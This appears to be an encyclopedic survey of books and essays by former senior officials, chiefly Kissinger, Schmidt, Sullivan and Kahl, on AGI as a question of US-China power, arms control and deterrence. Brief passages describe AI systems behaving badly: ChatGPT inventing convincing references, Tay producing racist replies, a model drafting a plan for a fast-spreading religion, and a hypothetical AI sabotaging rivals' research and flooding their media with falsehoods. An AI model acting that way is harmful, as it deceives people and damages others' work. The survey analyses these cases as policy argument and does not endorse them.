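# Books and essays by former senior officials on AGI as a near-term matter of state power

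## Who these authors are and what they mean by AGI

Since 2018, and far more often since 2023, former cabinet members, military commanders and White House aides have published books, essays and strategy papers about artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a matter of state power. AGI roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Many of these writers think it could shift the balance of power between the United States and China, perhaps within a few years, much as nuclear weapons shifted the balance between states after 1945. They disagree about how likely this is, and some have changed their emphasis quickly. In March 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who later led a US government commission on AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. The paper is about how states should handle AI far beyond human ability. That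 August, Schmidt and the technology researcher Selina Xu warned in a New York Times op-ed, *Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.*, that a fixation on AGI could leave the United States behind China.

### The authors and the posts they held

Here, "former senior official" means someone who held a senior government, military or intelligence post, or chaired an official body on defence or AI, and who writes after leaving it. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, wrote the earliest of these warnings in 2018. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China, is the main Chinese author. Most of the others are Americans who left office in 2023 or later. Mark Milley, the highest-ranking US military officer until 2023, wrote *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* (2024) with Eric Schmidt. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wrote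 *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with Tal Feldman, and later *The Tech High Ground* (2026) alone. Ben Buchanan, who advised the same White House on AI, wrote *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025) with Tantum Collins. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, wrote *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* with Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and later *The Myth of the AI Race*.

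Schmidt is the exception because he never ran a department or a command. He counts as a former senior official because he chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders advising the Pentagon, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. His co-authors on the March 2025 paper do not qualify. Fortune (2025) identified Hendrycks as director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Wang as chief executive of the AI company Scale AI.

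| Author | Qualifying post | Writing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Kissinger | US national security adviser and secretary of state under Nixon and Ford | Essays and books, 2018 to 2024 |
| Mark Milley | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2019 to 2023 | Milley and Schmidt |
| Jake Sullivan | US national security adviser, 2021 to 2025 | Sullivan and Feldman; Sullivan |
| Ben Buchanan | White House posts from 2021 to 2025, including special adviser for AI | Buchanan and Collins |
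| Colin Kahl | Under secretary of defense for policy, 2021 to 2023 | Kahl and Mitre; Kahl |
| Fu Ying | Vice foreign minister of China | Essays on AI and restraint, from 2020 |
| Eric Schmidt | Chair of the Defense Innovation Board and of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang; Milley and Schmidt; Schmidt and Xu |

Many of these books and essays have more than one author, so it is hard to tell whose view a given sentence represents. Feldman is a law student who previously built AI systems for the US government. Collins was a director on the National Security Council staff, a post well below Sullivan's.

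Holding high office also gives someone more authority on some questions than on others. Milley spent his career on how armies fight, which gave him no expertise on when AGI will arrive. Buchanan and Collins acknowledge the problem when they describe AI as a technology that government is "not inventing and about which it knows worryingly little". Former officials therefore presumably rely on AI companies and researchers for their timelines.

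### What the terms mean

AGI has no settled definition. In *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, Goldman (2025) traces the term to the physicist Mark Gubrud, who in 1997 wrote of systems that rival the human brain and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". He was writing about nanotechnology and international security, so the term had a military sense from the start. In the early 2000s the computer scientists Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss popularised a civilian definition, a system that can learn to do any cognitive task a competent human can. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

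The most exact of these definitions comes from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a paper by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues that lists Schmidt among its 33 authors. It defines AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental skills. Following a standard theory from human intelligence testing, the paper divides cognition into ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, hearing and speed. Graders give the AI tasks adapted from human tests. Each ability counts for 10 percent of the score, and 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27 percent. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 percent, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero in storing new long-term memories. Newer models have overtaken both. Because abilities can be this uneven, Schmidt and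 his colleagues caution against relying on the total score, since a system could reach 90 percent and still be unable to remember anything from the previous week.

Other researchers have criticised the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates it highly for naming its comparison group, but notes that it doesn't specify whether an AI that acts only when prompted would qualify. A defence planner would want to know, because a system that answers questions poses different dangers from one that runs an operation by itself. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the whole approach, arguing that human cognition is not meaningfully general and is therefore a poor standard for generality.

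A larger difficulty with the former officials' forecasts is that they define AGI by different standards. In the Wall Street Journal, a few months before his August op-ed, Schmidt tied AGI to systems at the level of the world's top scientists and expected them by about the end of the decade. Kahl and Mitre describe AGI as a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans. Matching a well-educated adult is a much lower standard than either, so a prediction of "AGI by 2030" could be right under one definition and wrong under another.

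Superintelligence is further off than AGI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Sullivan and Feldman use the word for AI that far outpaces people and can also improve itself, with each version inventing a better one. AGI and superintelligence don't cover every AI that could matter in a conflict. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues list several kinds that might come before or after AGI, including an AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can run a long cyber campaign against power grids or banks. A state could therefore face a grave threat from an AI that doesn't qualify as AGI.

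The other terms come from older debates on strategy and trade. Deterrence means discouraging an act by threatening a response that would harm the other side more than the act would benefit it. In mutual assured destruction (MAD), its nuclear form, each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither has reason to begin. The March 2025 paper uses MAD as the model for its proposed standoff, in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and related technology to other countries. Buchanan and Collins date the American controls on AI chips for China to the first Trump administration. Biden greatly expanded them, and the second Trump administration began to relax them in July 2025.

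Diffusion is the spread and use of existing AI, whether through an economy, an armed force or other countries. The word can be confusing because authors use it for things they want and things they fear. Sullivan and Feldman mostly mean the adoption of American systems abroad, which they favour, but they also describe chip controls as a way of "slowing diffusion", meaning the spread of know-how to rivals.

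### Three separate claims

In *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell lists four assumptions that he thinks national security officials came to share with Silicon Valley: competition with China matters above all else, AGI is close, whoever gets there first will probably win, and America's great advantage is its control of the necessary chips. He counts Sullivan and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, among the believers, though he doubts that AGI is close. Former officials often also claim that AI is already transforming war. Three of these ideas need to be considered separately because the evidence for each is different: AI is changing war now, AGI is near, and the first state to build it will gain lasting power.

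The claim about present-day war has the most direct support. Milley and Schmidt open with Ukraine, where thousands of drones use AI to avoid obstacles and pick out possible targets, and where AI models help predict where to strike. Axios' *U.S. not ready for era of robotic, AI world wars* (2023) quotes an earlier report that Milley wrote shortly before retiring from the military, in which he calls the change in the character of war "unprecedented" and warns that time is running out to keep an American advantage. How far the change has gone is debatable. According to NHPR's *Why the U.S. isn’t ready for wars of the future* (2024), Milley and Schmidt hold that technology has changed warfare more in a few recent years than in the decades that brought the aeroplane, radio and mechanisation, though armies have so far made only minimal use of it. None of this requires AGI. A drone that recognises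 a tank uses narrow AI, and even widespread use of such drones is almost no evidence of when a machine will match a well-educated adult.

These authors' forecasts for AGI fall within a few years of one another. Schmidt said in April 2025 that AGI would arrive "within three to five years", as Goldman reports. Buchanan expected transformative AI before the end of the decade, according to Lee's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* (2025). Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, said in his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that the country had perhaps three years to act. By August 2025 Schmidt and Xu were calling the date uncertain. They cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, in which more than three quarters of 475 respondents thought current approaches unlikely to produce a breakthrough to AGI. The survey is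 weaker evidence than it looks, because it recorded opinion about the methods of the time and predates the models of 2026.

The argument for lasting power depends on what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call an intelligence recursion, which is AI research done entirely by AI systems. Suppose an AI does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The leading state could then use its systems for weapons research and look for ways to locate every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher. Finding them all would undo its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The three authors write that such a lead might last for years or indefinitely. They present this as a danger because it would tempt states to gamble on systems they cannot control.

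Kahl and Mitre answer that being first may not be decisive, because China's best models trail America's by only months and much depends on which country uses AI in its armed forces and factories. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. It puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, while Washington kept tightening export controls. These are good reasons to doubt that a lead lasts under present conditions, when laboratories still depend on human researchers. They do not fully answer the argument from recursion, which concerns what happens once that dependence ends. The underlying disagreement is about whether a self-improving system would pull ahead faster than a rival could copy it, and nobody has yet observed such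 a case.

Sullivan and Feldman offer the clearest way to separate these questions. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long while, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced systems or concentrating on using existing ones. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and the right policy depends on which one we are in. If superintelligence is attainable, copying is hard and China is racing, they think Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project. If copying is easy instead, a single national project loses most of its value, because rivals would soon have whatever it built. Superintelligence is attainable in both worlds, so that alone can't determine the policy. The essay fits oddly with Farrell's account, because Sullivan treats as open several questions on which Farrell described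 him as convinced. Either Sullivan changed his mind or Farrell oversimplified his views.

Governments can also separate these claims, expecting a decisive winner in AI without mentioning AGI, the technology that was supposed to produce one. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), an op-ed in The Center Square, notes with approval that the White House's July 2025 AI plan never mentions AGI. Yet Kahl reads the same plan as treating AI as a race with one finish line and one winner.

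### How the writing reaches government

Foreign Affairs, the magazine of the Council on Foreign Relations, publishes much of this work and carries essays by both serving and former officials. Its November/December 2023 issue included essays by Sullivan, then national security adviser, by the former defence secretary Robert Gates, and by Michèle Flournoy, who had earlier held Kahl's post at the Pentagon and wrote about military AI.

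Commissions can influence policy more formally, since they exist to make recommendations to Congress. Farrell thinks Schmidt did more than anyone else to shape the Washington view, through his talks and his leadership of the AI commission. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project for advanced AI, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote partly to oppose that proposal.

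Think tanks supply the detail. Farrell, drawing on reporting by the China specialist Graham Webster, points to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where researchers combined arguments about the importance of AGI with studies of the chip supply chain and China's weak points in it.

Former officials also testify to congressional committees and brief legislators and staff in person. The Federation of American Scientists held one such meeting in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and describes it in *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). Policymakers and specialists discussed what signs might warn of more general and autonomous AI, and which preparations would make sense whether or not it came.

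The influence of these books and essays is hard to measure. Several people who served under Biden told Webster that key officials thought AI was nearing a point where it could give one nation major military and economic advantages, and that this belief helped to justify the chip controls. So the idea had reached the White House while Sullivan and Buchanan were working there, and they took it from government into print with the later essays they are now known for.

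## The first warnings, 2018 to 2022

Former officials wrote about AI for several years before many of them thought AGI was near. Between 2018 and 2022 they wrote mostly about systems that already existed, such as programs that played chess or found new drugs. They worried that people would come to depend on machines whose reasoning nobody could follow, and that China would make better use of AI than the United States. They rarely mentioned AGI, and when they did, they described it as a distant research goal.

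### Kissinger's essay of 2018

Kissinger's *How the Enlightenment Ends* appeared in The Atlantic in June 2018, when he was 95. Three years earlier, he had nearly skipped a conference session on AI, but stayed when the speaker described a program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In the months that followed, a program named AlphaGo beat the world's best players. Kissinger, who admitted he lacked technical competence, arranged informal discussions with people from technology and the humanities, and these left him more worried. He wondered whether humanity might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend.

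Kissinger argues that the printing press let people search for knowledge through evidence, that reason displaced faith as the main authority, and that the modern world order grew out of that change. He thinks the internet has already begun to undo that change, because it rewards speed over reflection and leaves political leaders, under pressure from many small groups, no time to think. In his view, AI goes further because it can produce results that work but that no one can explain. The philosopher Yuk Hui (2019), replying to the essay in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, reads Kissinger as saying that a technology rooted in Enlightenment thought is overtaking the philosophy it came from.

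Kissinger names three dangers. An AI may misread its instructions because it lacks context, as when Tay, a chatbot designed to make friendly conversation in the style of a 19-year-old girl, began producing racist and sexist replies. It may also do what people ask but change them in the process. Go players used to study the game partly for strategies they could apply elsewhere in life, whereas AlphaGo plays only to win. Finally, an AI may reach the right answer but be unable to explain it. Kissinger writes that people in every earlier age had some way of explaining the world, from religion in the Middle Ages to ideology in the 20th century. He asks what will become of human consciousness if AI surpasses people's ability to explain the world.

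The last danger bears most directly on government. If a program with an excellent record recommends that a president move troops but can't produce an explanation, the president has no way to check the advice and can defend the decision to Congress or an ally only by pointing to the program's record. Political institutions would remain in place, but leaders could no longer give the reasons they are supposed to give for their decisions.

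Parts of the essay overstate what the systems of 2018 could do. Kissinger writes that ordinary automation deals with means while AI "establishes its own objectives". Yet he also says that AI playing Go has only one purpose, to win, and its designers chose that purpose. The mistake doesn't undermine his point about explanation, which requires only that people can't follow how a machine reaches a goal they gave it.

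Kissinger mentions general AI in a single sentence, noting that researchers now want a "generally intelligent" system able to carry out tasks in several fields. He asks where AI will be in five years but doesn't answer, and he gives no date for general AI. The closest he comes to a forecast is that driverless cars would probably be common within a decade.

As a remedy, he proposed a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to develop a national vision for AI and relate it to humanistic traditions. He feared that governments would look mainly at AI's uses in security and intelligence. The commission that Congress created that same year, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), had a mandate much closer to what he feared. The *Preface* to its final report lists the subjects that the law told it to examine, which include ethics but also national competitiveness,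 technological advantage, investment, the workforce and military risk.

### *The Age of AI*

Kissinger continued the work with Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The Metamorphosis*, another Atlantic essay, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher (2019) called the AI revolution unstoppable and argued that trying to halt it would only leave the future to others. They warned in the introduction that AI might destabilise "everything from nuclear détente to human friendships". They did not claim that AGI was close, but later writers applied their argument against halting AI to AGI.

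The three men expanded these ideas into a book, *The Age of AI* (2021), which relies on three examples and treats them all as "mere first steps". AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, started with only the rules of chess, played against itself for a few hours and then beat the strongest existing chess program in a style human players had not seen before. MIT researchers found the antibiotic halicin by training a model on the known effects of many molecules and then using it to search for a new one that would kill bacteria. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, wrote text that resembled a person's.

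Halicin is the most important example in their argument. They write that even after the discovery, people could not say precisely why the drug worked, and that the AI had detected aspects of reality that humans had missed and perhaps cannot detect. This is Kissinger's worry of 2018 with a better example, because a new antibiotic is more useful than a new chess opening. The example also shows a limit of the worry, since doctors can test a drug on bacteria, animals and patients without knowing how it works, and they have long used drugs they didn't understand. A general can't test advice about a nuclear crisis in the same way, so unexplained results are more dangerous in strategy than in medicine.

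The book is noncommittal about AGI. It says that scientists and philosophers disagree about whether AGI is even possible, and it sets no date. It is much more definite about the present, saying that humans still control AI and must shape it with their values.

Reviewers also read it as a book about the present. The political scientist Joseph Nye, a former Pentagon official, took its message to be that the age of AI had already arrived and nobody needed to wait for a science-fiction future. Nye (2021) also highlighted its warning that AI would challenge the primacy of human reason. The review *The Age of AI*, in the US Air Force's journal Strategic Studies Quarterly, called the book a fascinating exploration that challenges traditional beliefs.

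The main complaint was that the material was thin. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Age of A.I.*, found the questions about geopolitics thought-provoking but the treatment of daily life cursory, and objected that AlphaZero and halicin kept coming up. *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also called the stories familiar. AlphaZero's success at chess and the discovery of halicin are weak evidence that AI would soon surpass statesmen at their own work. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a laboratory can measure whether a molecule kills bacteria, but diplomacy has neither advantage.

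### The commission's report of March 2021

Schmidt chaired the commission while the book was in preparation. His vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and the 15 members included senior figures from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, whose presence later led to complaints about conflicts of interest. The final report ran to 756 pages, according to VentureBeat.

Its main message was that the United States was unprepared. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort in future conflicts", and described China as already an equal in many areas of AI and ahead in some applications. They quoted Kissinger on the statesman's dilemma, that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least. Their recommendations were about money, people and factories:

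- a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House
- an academy to train technical staff for the government
- $40 billion for federal AI research
- perhaps $35 billion to revive American chipmaking, since a single plant 110 miles across the water from China made most of the world's most advanced chips

The letter also contains the report's best-known deadline, that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must be "AI-ready" by 2025. This was a target for government, not a prediction of when AI would reach human level, and a military could meet it with the AI of 2021. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, the chapter on the armed forces, explains that an AI-ready military would have personnel with basic digital skills and access to the necessary software and digital infrastructure.

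AGI takes up very little of the report. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, an introductory chapter, lists "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence" last among five frontiers of research, after topics such as human-machine teamwork and more energy-efficient chips. In a January 2021 draft, NSCAI gave the topic one paragraph of about 200 words. The commission wrote that people, unlike the AI of the time, carry skills from one task to another and reason with a great deal of common sense. It thought more general AI would have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security, but that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". The commissioners still wanted the United States to work towards more general AI as a long-term goal.

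The commissioners also differed from later writers on what winning would mean. NSCAI's *Executive Summary* says the race for AI supremacy is not like the space race to the moon. In the draft, the advantage goes to whoever first turns AI developments into applications, and as AI spreads, states will differ less in the quality of their technology than in how they use it. Kahl and Mitre made much the same argument years later.

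Schmidt also didn't mention AGI in a public interview that month, the Hoover Institution's *Eric Schmidt Talks About The Great Sino-US Tech War* (2021). When the hosts asked what would show that America had fallen behind, he pointed to fast mobile networks, saying China had 720,000 5G stations and America about 50,000. He thought software ideas leaked between the two countries so quickly that neither could gain much from them, and he wanted America to stay two generations ahead in chips instead. If he was right, being first to invent a new AI method would bring only a short lead. Four years later, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote, warned of a lead that might last indefinitely.

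### Why AI unsettles deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing roughly what the other has and having some time to think. Kissinger had helped build the system that provided this, negotiating the first agreement to cap American and Soviet nuclear weapons in 1972. Both sides could check the numbers because satellites can photograph missile silos. In their book's chapter on security, he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher contrast those weapons with AI, which rivals cannot see or count.

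NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the commission's final report, describes in more detail how a war might start by accident. The commissioners expect AI to speed up fighting and leave less time to calm a crisis. Competition makes this worse, because states under pressure may rush untested systems into service and favour designs that react faster than a person can supervise. Fighting could then escalate unintentionally if a system failed, if two sides' machines interacted in untested ways, or if a person or a machine misread a signal.

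Arms control is a poor remedy because inspectors can't easily tell what a weapon's software does. A drone that waits for a human to approve each strike may look identical to one that doesn't. The commissioners write that foreign inspectors would need access to the code at short notice to tell them apart, and that states are unlikely to allow this because it would expose their weapons' secrets. Even if states did allow it, a software update could remove the need for human approval after an inspection.

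The commissioners therefore looked for smaller steps. They wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. Russia had reportedly once installed a "dead hand" system to automate the launch decision, and Chinese representatives in unofficial talks had hesitated to promise that humans would keep making it. The commissioners thought such promises might help even though nobody could verify them, because a state that believes its rivals have kept humans in charge has less reason to automate its own launches.

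They also proposed discussing AI in the existing security talks with Russia and opening similar talks with China, which might lead to rules like those of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Software "tripwires" could stop an automated exchange from escalating until a human stepped in. For verification, they suggested research on weapons that keep tamper-proof records of their actions, which inspectors could check without seeing the code. The United States had set a precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy in the 1970s, when it gave the Soviet Union the technology for locks that prevent the unauthorised arming of a nuclear weapon.

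The commissioners would not support a global ban on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts their view with that of campaigners. The commissioners held that well-tested autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war, while the campaigners doubt that machines can be trusted to do so. The commission's reasoning is somewhat inconsistent. It rejected a ban partly because compliance would be impossible to verify and Russian and Chinese commitments would probably be empty, yet it asked both governments to promise to keep nuclear launches under human control, which raises the same problems. The commission may have favored the nuclear promise because human control of launches was already American policy, so the promise would not restrict the United States further, as a ban would.

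All of these dangers come from AI inside weapons and command systems, and narrow AI is enough to cause them. The chapter does not mention that a state might attack a rival to stop it from building AGI, which became the central idea of Schmidt's 2025 paper.

### How far away AGI seemed

The commission's caution was ordinary for its time. Stanford University's long-running AI100 study also considered the question in 2021, in *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* It classed all the leading applications of the day as narrow AI, though many researchers were pursuing something more general.

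The commissioners put the next breakthroughs decades away, though they had reason to doubt that estimate. A page or two before the paragraph on AGI, they remark that forecasting AI is difficult, and that five years earlier few people would have predicted programs that write almost like humans.

Schmidt's circle changed its estimate within four years. When the commission closed, its staff wanted to carry on, and AI Today (2025) reports that Kissinger suggested as a model a project he had run in the 1950s, which brought together experts from business, the military and universities. Schmidt then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) on that model. In January 2025, SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025) predicted "the next level of AGI" that same year. The memo uses a scale on which AGI arrives in levels, so reaching the next one need not mean matching people at everything. The sources it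 cites for the date include a blog post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which was selling the technology.

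## Kissinger's arms-control proposal and last book, 2023 to 2024

Two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, Kissinger called AI the new frontier of arms control and warned of "a mad race for some catastrophe" if the leading powers failed to limit it, according to the columnist David Ignatius in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*. ChatGPT let anyone question a machine about politics and get a fluent answer, and more than a million people signed up within days. In the last year of his life, Kissinger turned from the effect of AI on human thought to what Washington and Beijing should do about the technology.

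### From ChatGPT to Beijing

In February 2023 the Wall Street Journal published *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, who had also written *The Age of AI* together. Kissinger had complained in 2018 that AI produces answers nobody can explain. They apply that complaint to ChatGPT, which distils billions of items of text, and conclude that AI adds to human knowledge without adding to human understanding.

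They also asked the program for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology. One title was real but had the wrong date, and the rest were convincing inventions. They then asked for a short essay on AGI and arms control in Kissinger's style. According to its opening lines, AGI might either bring stability by taking over decisions about nuclear deterrence or upset the balance of power. They don't mention AGI anywhere else in the article.

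They expected AI to concentrate power, at least at first. They put the cost of training the biggest models at more than $1 billion each, so they thought a few companies and superpowers would control a small number of them for the next decade. They thought power might spread later, as older models became cheaper, but it began to spread in less than two years. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that anyone could download and modify, as Schmidt noted in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI* (2025).

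The essay's weakest passage is about physics. The authors take quantum theory to hold that observation creates reality, and they suggest that very fast machine observers might therefore speed up changes in reality itself. Laboratory detectors already make enormous numbers of quantum measurements, and connecting them to an AI wouldn't change the physics. Gizmodo ridiculed the idea that a program that can't do elementary arithmetic could lead to the collapse of reality. The ridicule is fair to the quantum argument but not to the rest of the essay, because a program that can't add can still mislead people about politics.

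They recommended scepticism, better teaching and strong cultural norms, which they preferred to legal enforcement. Eight months later, Kissinger called for a summit.

Much of what he learned in between came from people building the technology. Schmidt introduced him to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, Ralph Losey retells Schmidt's story of how Kissinger tested one of Amodei's models by asking it to design a religion that would spread quickly. The model's detailed plan convinced him of AI's power. Nobody tried the plan, so the test showed only that the model could write a persuasive one.

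In May 2023 Kissinger said he wanted to draw attention to AI's dangers as he had to those of nuclear weapons, but he called AI a "totally new problem" (Bove, *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*, 2023). He also told an interviewer that in the past, powers like China and America would inevitably have fought, but that mutual assured destruction and AI had changed the situation (Fortune, 2023).

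That July, Kissinger and Schmidt met China's top leaders in Beijing. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account, *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), describes a meeting on 20 July in the villa where Kissinger had met Chinese leaders on his first visit. It covers Taiwan and the history of US-China relations, and mentions neither AI nor Schmidt. According to Newser's *Kissinger gets a warm welcome from Xi Jinping*, however, officials said Kissinger discussed AI during the trip, while American officials stressed that he was travelling as a private citizen.

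Almost two years later, Schmidt and Xu wrote in a New York Times op-ed, excerpted in New Savanna's *The Middle Kingdom Rising* (2025), that the leaders "did not appear to fully grasp the power of artificial intelligence". When Xu went back 19 months after the meeting, people talked about DeepSeek over dinner. The contrast suited an op-ed about how quickly China had caught up, and Chinese leaders may have told a visiting American very little. But if Schmidt judged them correctly, it made sense for Kissinger to propose that the two presidents begin by telling each other what dangers they saw.

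### The proposal for arms control

Kissinger wrote the proposal with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense. Foreign Affairs published it as *The Path to AI Arms Control* on 13 October 2023. Kissinger and Allison had spent two years discussing AI with technology leaders, and they thought the risk of catastrophe was serious enough for governments to act before anyone could be sure of it.

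Kissinger and Allison first examine a failed plan to control atomic weapons. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, proposed sharing the atomic monopoly with Britain and the Soviet Union. A committee under Dean Acheson turned this into a plan for a United Nations authority that would be the sole owner of atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Kissinger and Allison conclude that no great power will give up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. Even Britain and France, which had American protection, built their own bombs. The two authors think that several proposals of 2023 ignored this lesson, including Elon Musk's demand for a six-month pause and the psychologist Gary Marcus's demand for a global body to control AI.

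They draw more hope from what the superpowers did agree on. Neither wanted other states to get the bomb. Each also had reason to fear a terrorist or rogue officer on the other's territory, so they told each other how they guarded their weapons. Fear of retaliation also gave them a reason to limit their own weapons. In 1962 American intelligence estimated that even after a successful US first strike, the Soviet response might kill 62 million Americans. Once both governments accepted that they couldn't escape this danger, they limited missile defences in 1972 so that neither would feel it had to strike first in a crisis. In 1991 they agreed to cut their missile launchers.

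Kissinger and Allison also explain how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Governments developed nuclear weapons, while private companies are developing AI, and companies competing with one another will give too little weight to the national interest. Rivals can count warheads but not advances in AI, as *The Age of AI* had already pointed out. Nuclear arms control also took decades, and AI is moving too fast for that. They want restraints in place before machines begin to set their own objectives, and they write that some experts expect this within five years. Kissinger had written in 2018 that AI was already doing this, but the essay doesn't mention the change.

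At home, they wanted every company able to train leading models to set up a group to study the consequences. They also wanted a national commission, modeled on Schmidt's NSCAI, to propose binding safeguards. These would include testing new models for extreme risks before release and continuously assessing the computing power needed for training.

Abroad, they wanted President Biden and President Xi to talk privately, perhaps right after a regional summit in San Francisco that November. Each would explain how he personally judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. An unofficial group of American and Chinese scientists would prepare the next round of talks. Countries with advanced AI would later negotiate an international framework and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects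 nuclear sites. States would give up less control to such an agency than to the one Acheson proposed, because it would inspect facilities but not own them.

The proposal is detailed about who should meet but vague about what they should agree to. Kissinger and Allison never specify which kinds of AI the two countries should forbid, and although they argue that AI is hard to observe, they don't explain how either side would check on the other. Inspectors could count chips and datacentres, and Kissinger and Allison write that only America and China have the computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. But they suggest monitoring that capacity only as a domestic measure.

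The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* raises the political objection that Washington would be asking Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while using export controls to keep advanced chips out of China. Cold War precedent partly answers this objection, since the United States restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc throughout the arms talks. But the chip controls apply to the technology under discussion, and Beijing would probably want them relaxed as part of any deal.

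A year later, Allison (2024), in *National Insecurity of AI*, still recommended the essay as a place to start. Little had come of the proposal. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as NSCAI had urged in 2021, but the two countries' other meetings on AI that year were unproductive, according to Mitchell Reiss (2025), in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, renewed the call for AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), but he saw little sign of an agreement.

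### *Genesis* on politics and security

Kissinger died on 29 November 2023, aged 100. Schmidt said Kissinger had finished the last chapter of a new book the week before. Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former chief research and strategy officer at Microsoft, completed the manuscript, which came out as Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt's *Genesis* (2024). In a promotional video, an AI-generated Kissinger warned that humanity was trying to wield a power it could not understand, as The Hill reported in *Kissinger on AI*.

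According to the Kirkus Reviews summary, *Genesis* (2024) imagines a machine that always makes the correct political choice. Citizens and elected leaders might resent giving up their freedom to decide, while autocrats might welcome such a machine. Sean Coleman, in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, finds the book most compelling in its concern that a few companies could have more influence over AI than the governments that are supposed to regulate them.

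The chapter on security covers the period before anyone has superintelligence. It argues that whoever gets superintelligence first might want to make sure that nobody else does. Rivals would expect this, and each would have reason to act early. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024) make the argument in similar words in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs essay from the same month. They define superintelligence as a hypothetical AI more intelligent than a human, a lower standard than the one Schmidt adopted four months later.

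The first owner might not need to start a war. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is thought to have ruined a fifth of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the authors suggest that an AI could sabotage a rival's research in the same way and be harder to trace. It could also flood the rival's media with alarming falsehoods until the public there turned against AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, by contrast, the threat of sabotage comes mainly from states that are behind the leader.

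Secrecy makes the problem worse, because no government could be sure of its position in the race. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that America was building an atomic bomb when its scientists stopped publishing on fission. AI companies might likewise stop publishing, or publish misleading results. Even accurate information might not help much, since a sudden breakthrough could move a competitor from last place into the lead. The three authors therefore expect governments to put speed and secrecy ahead of safety.

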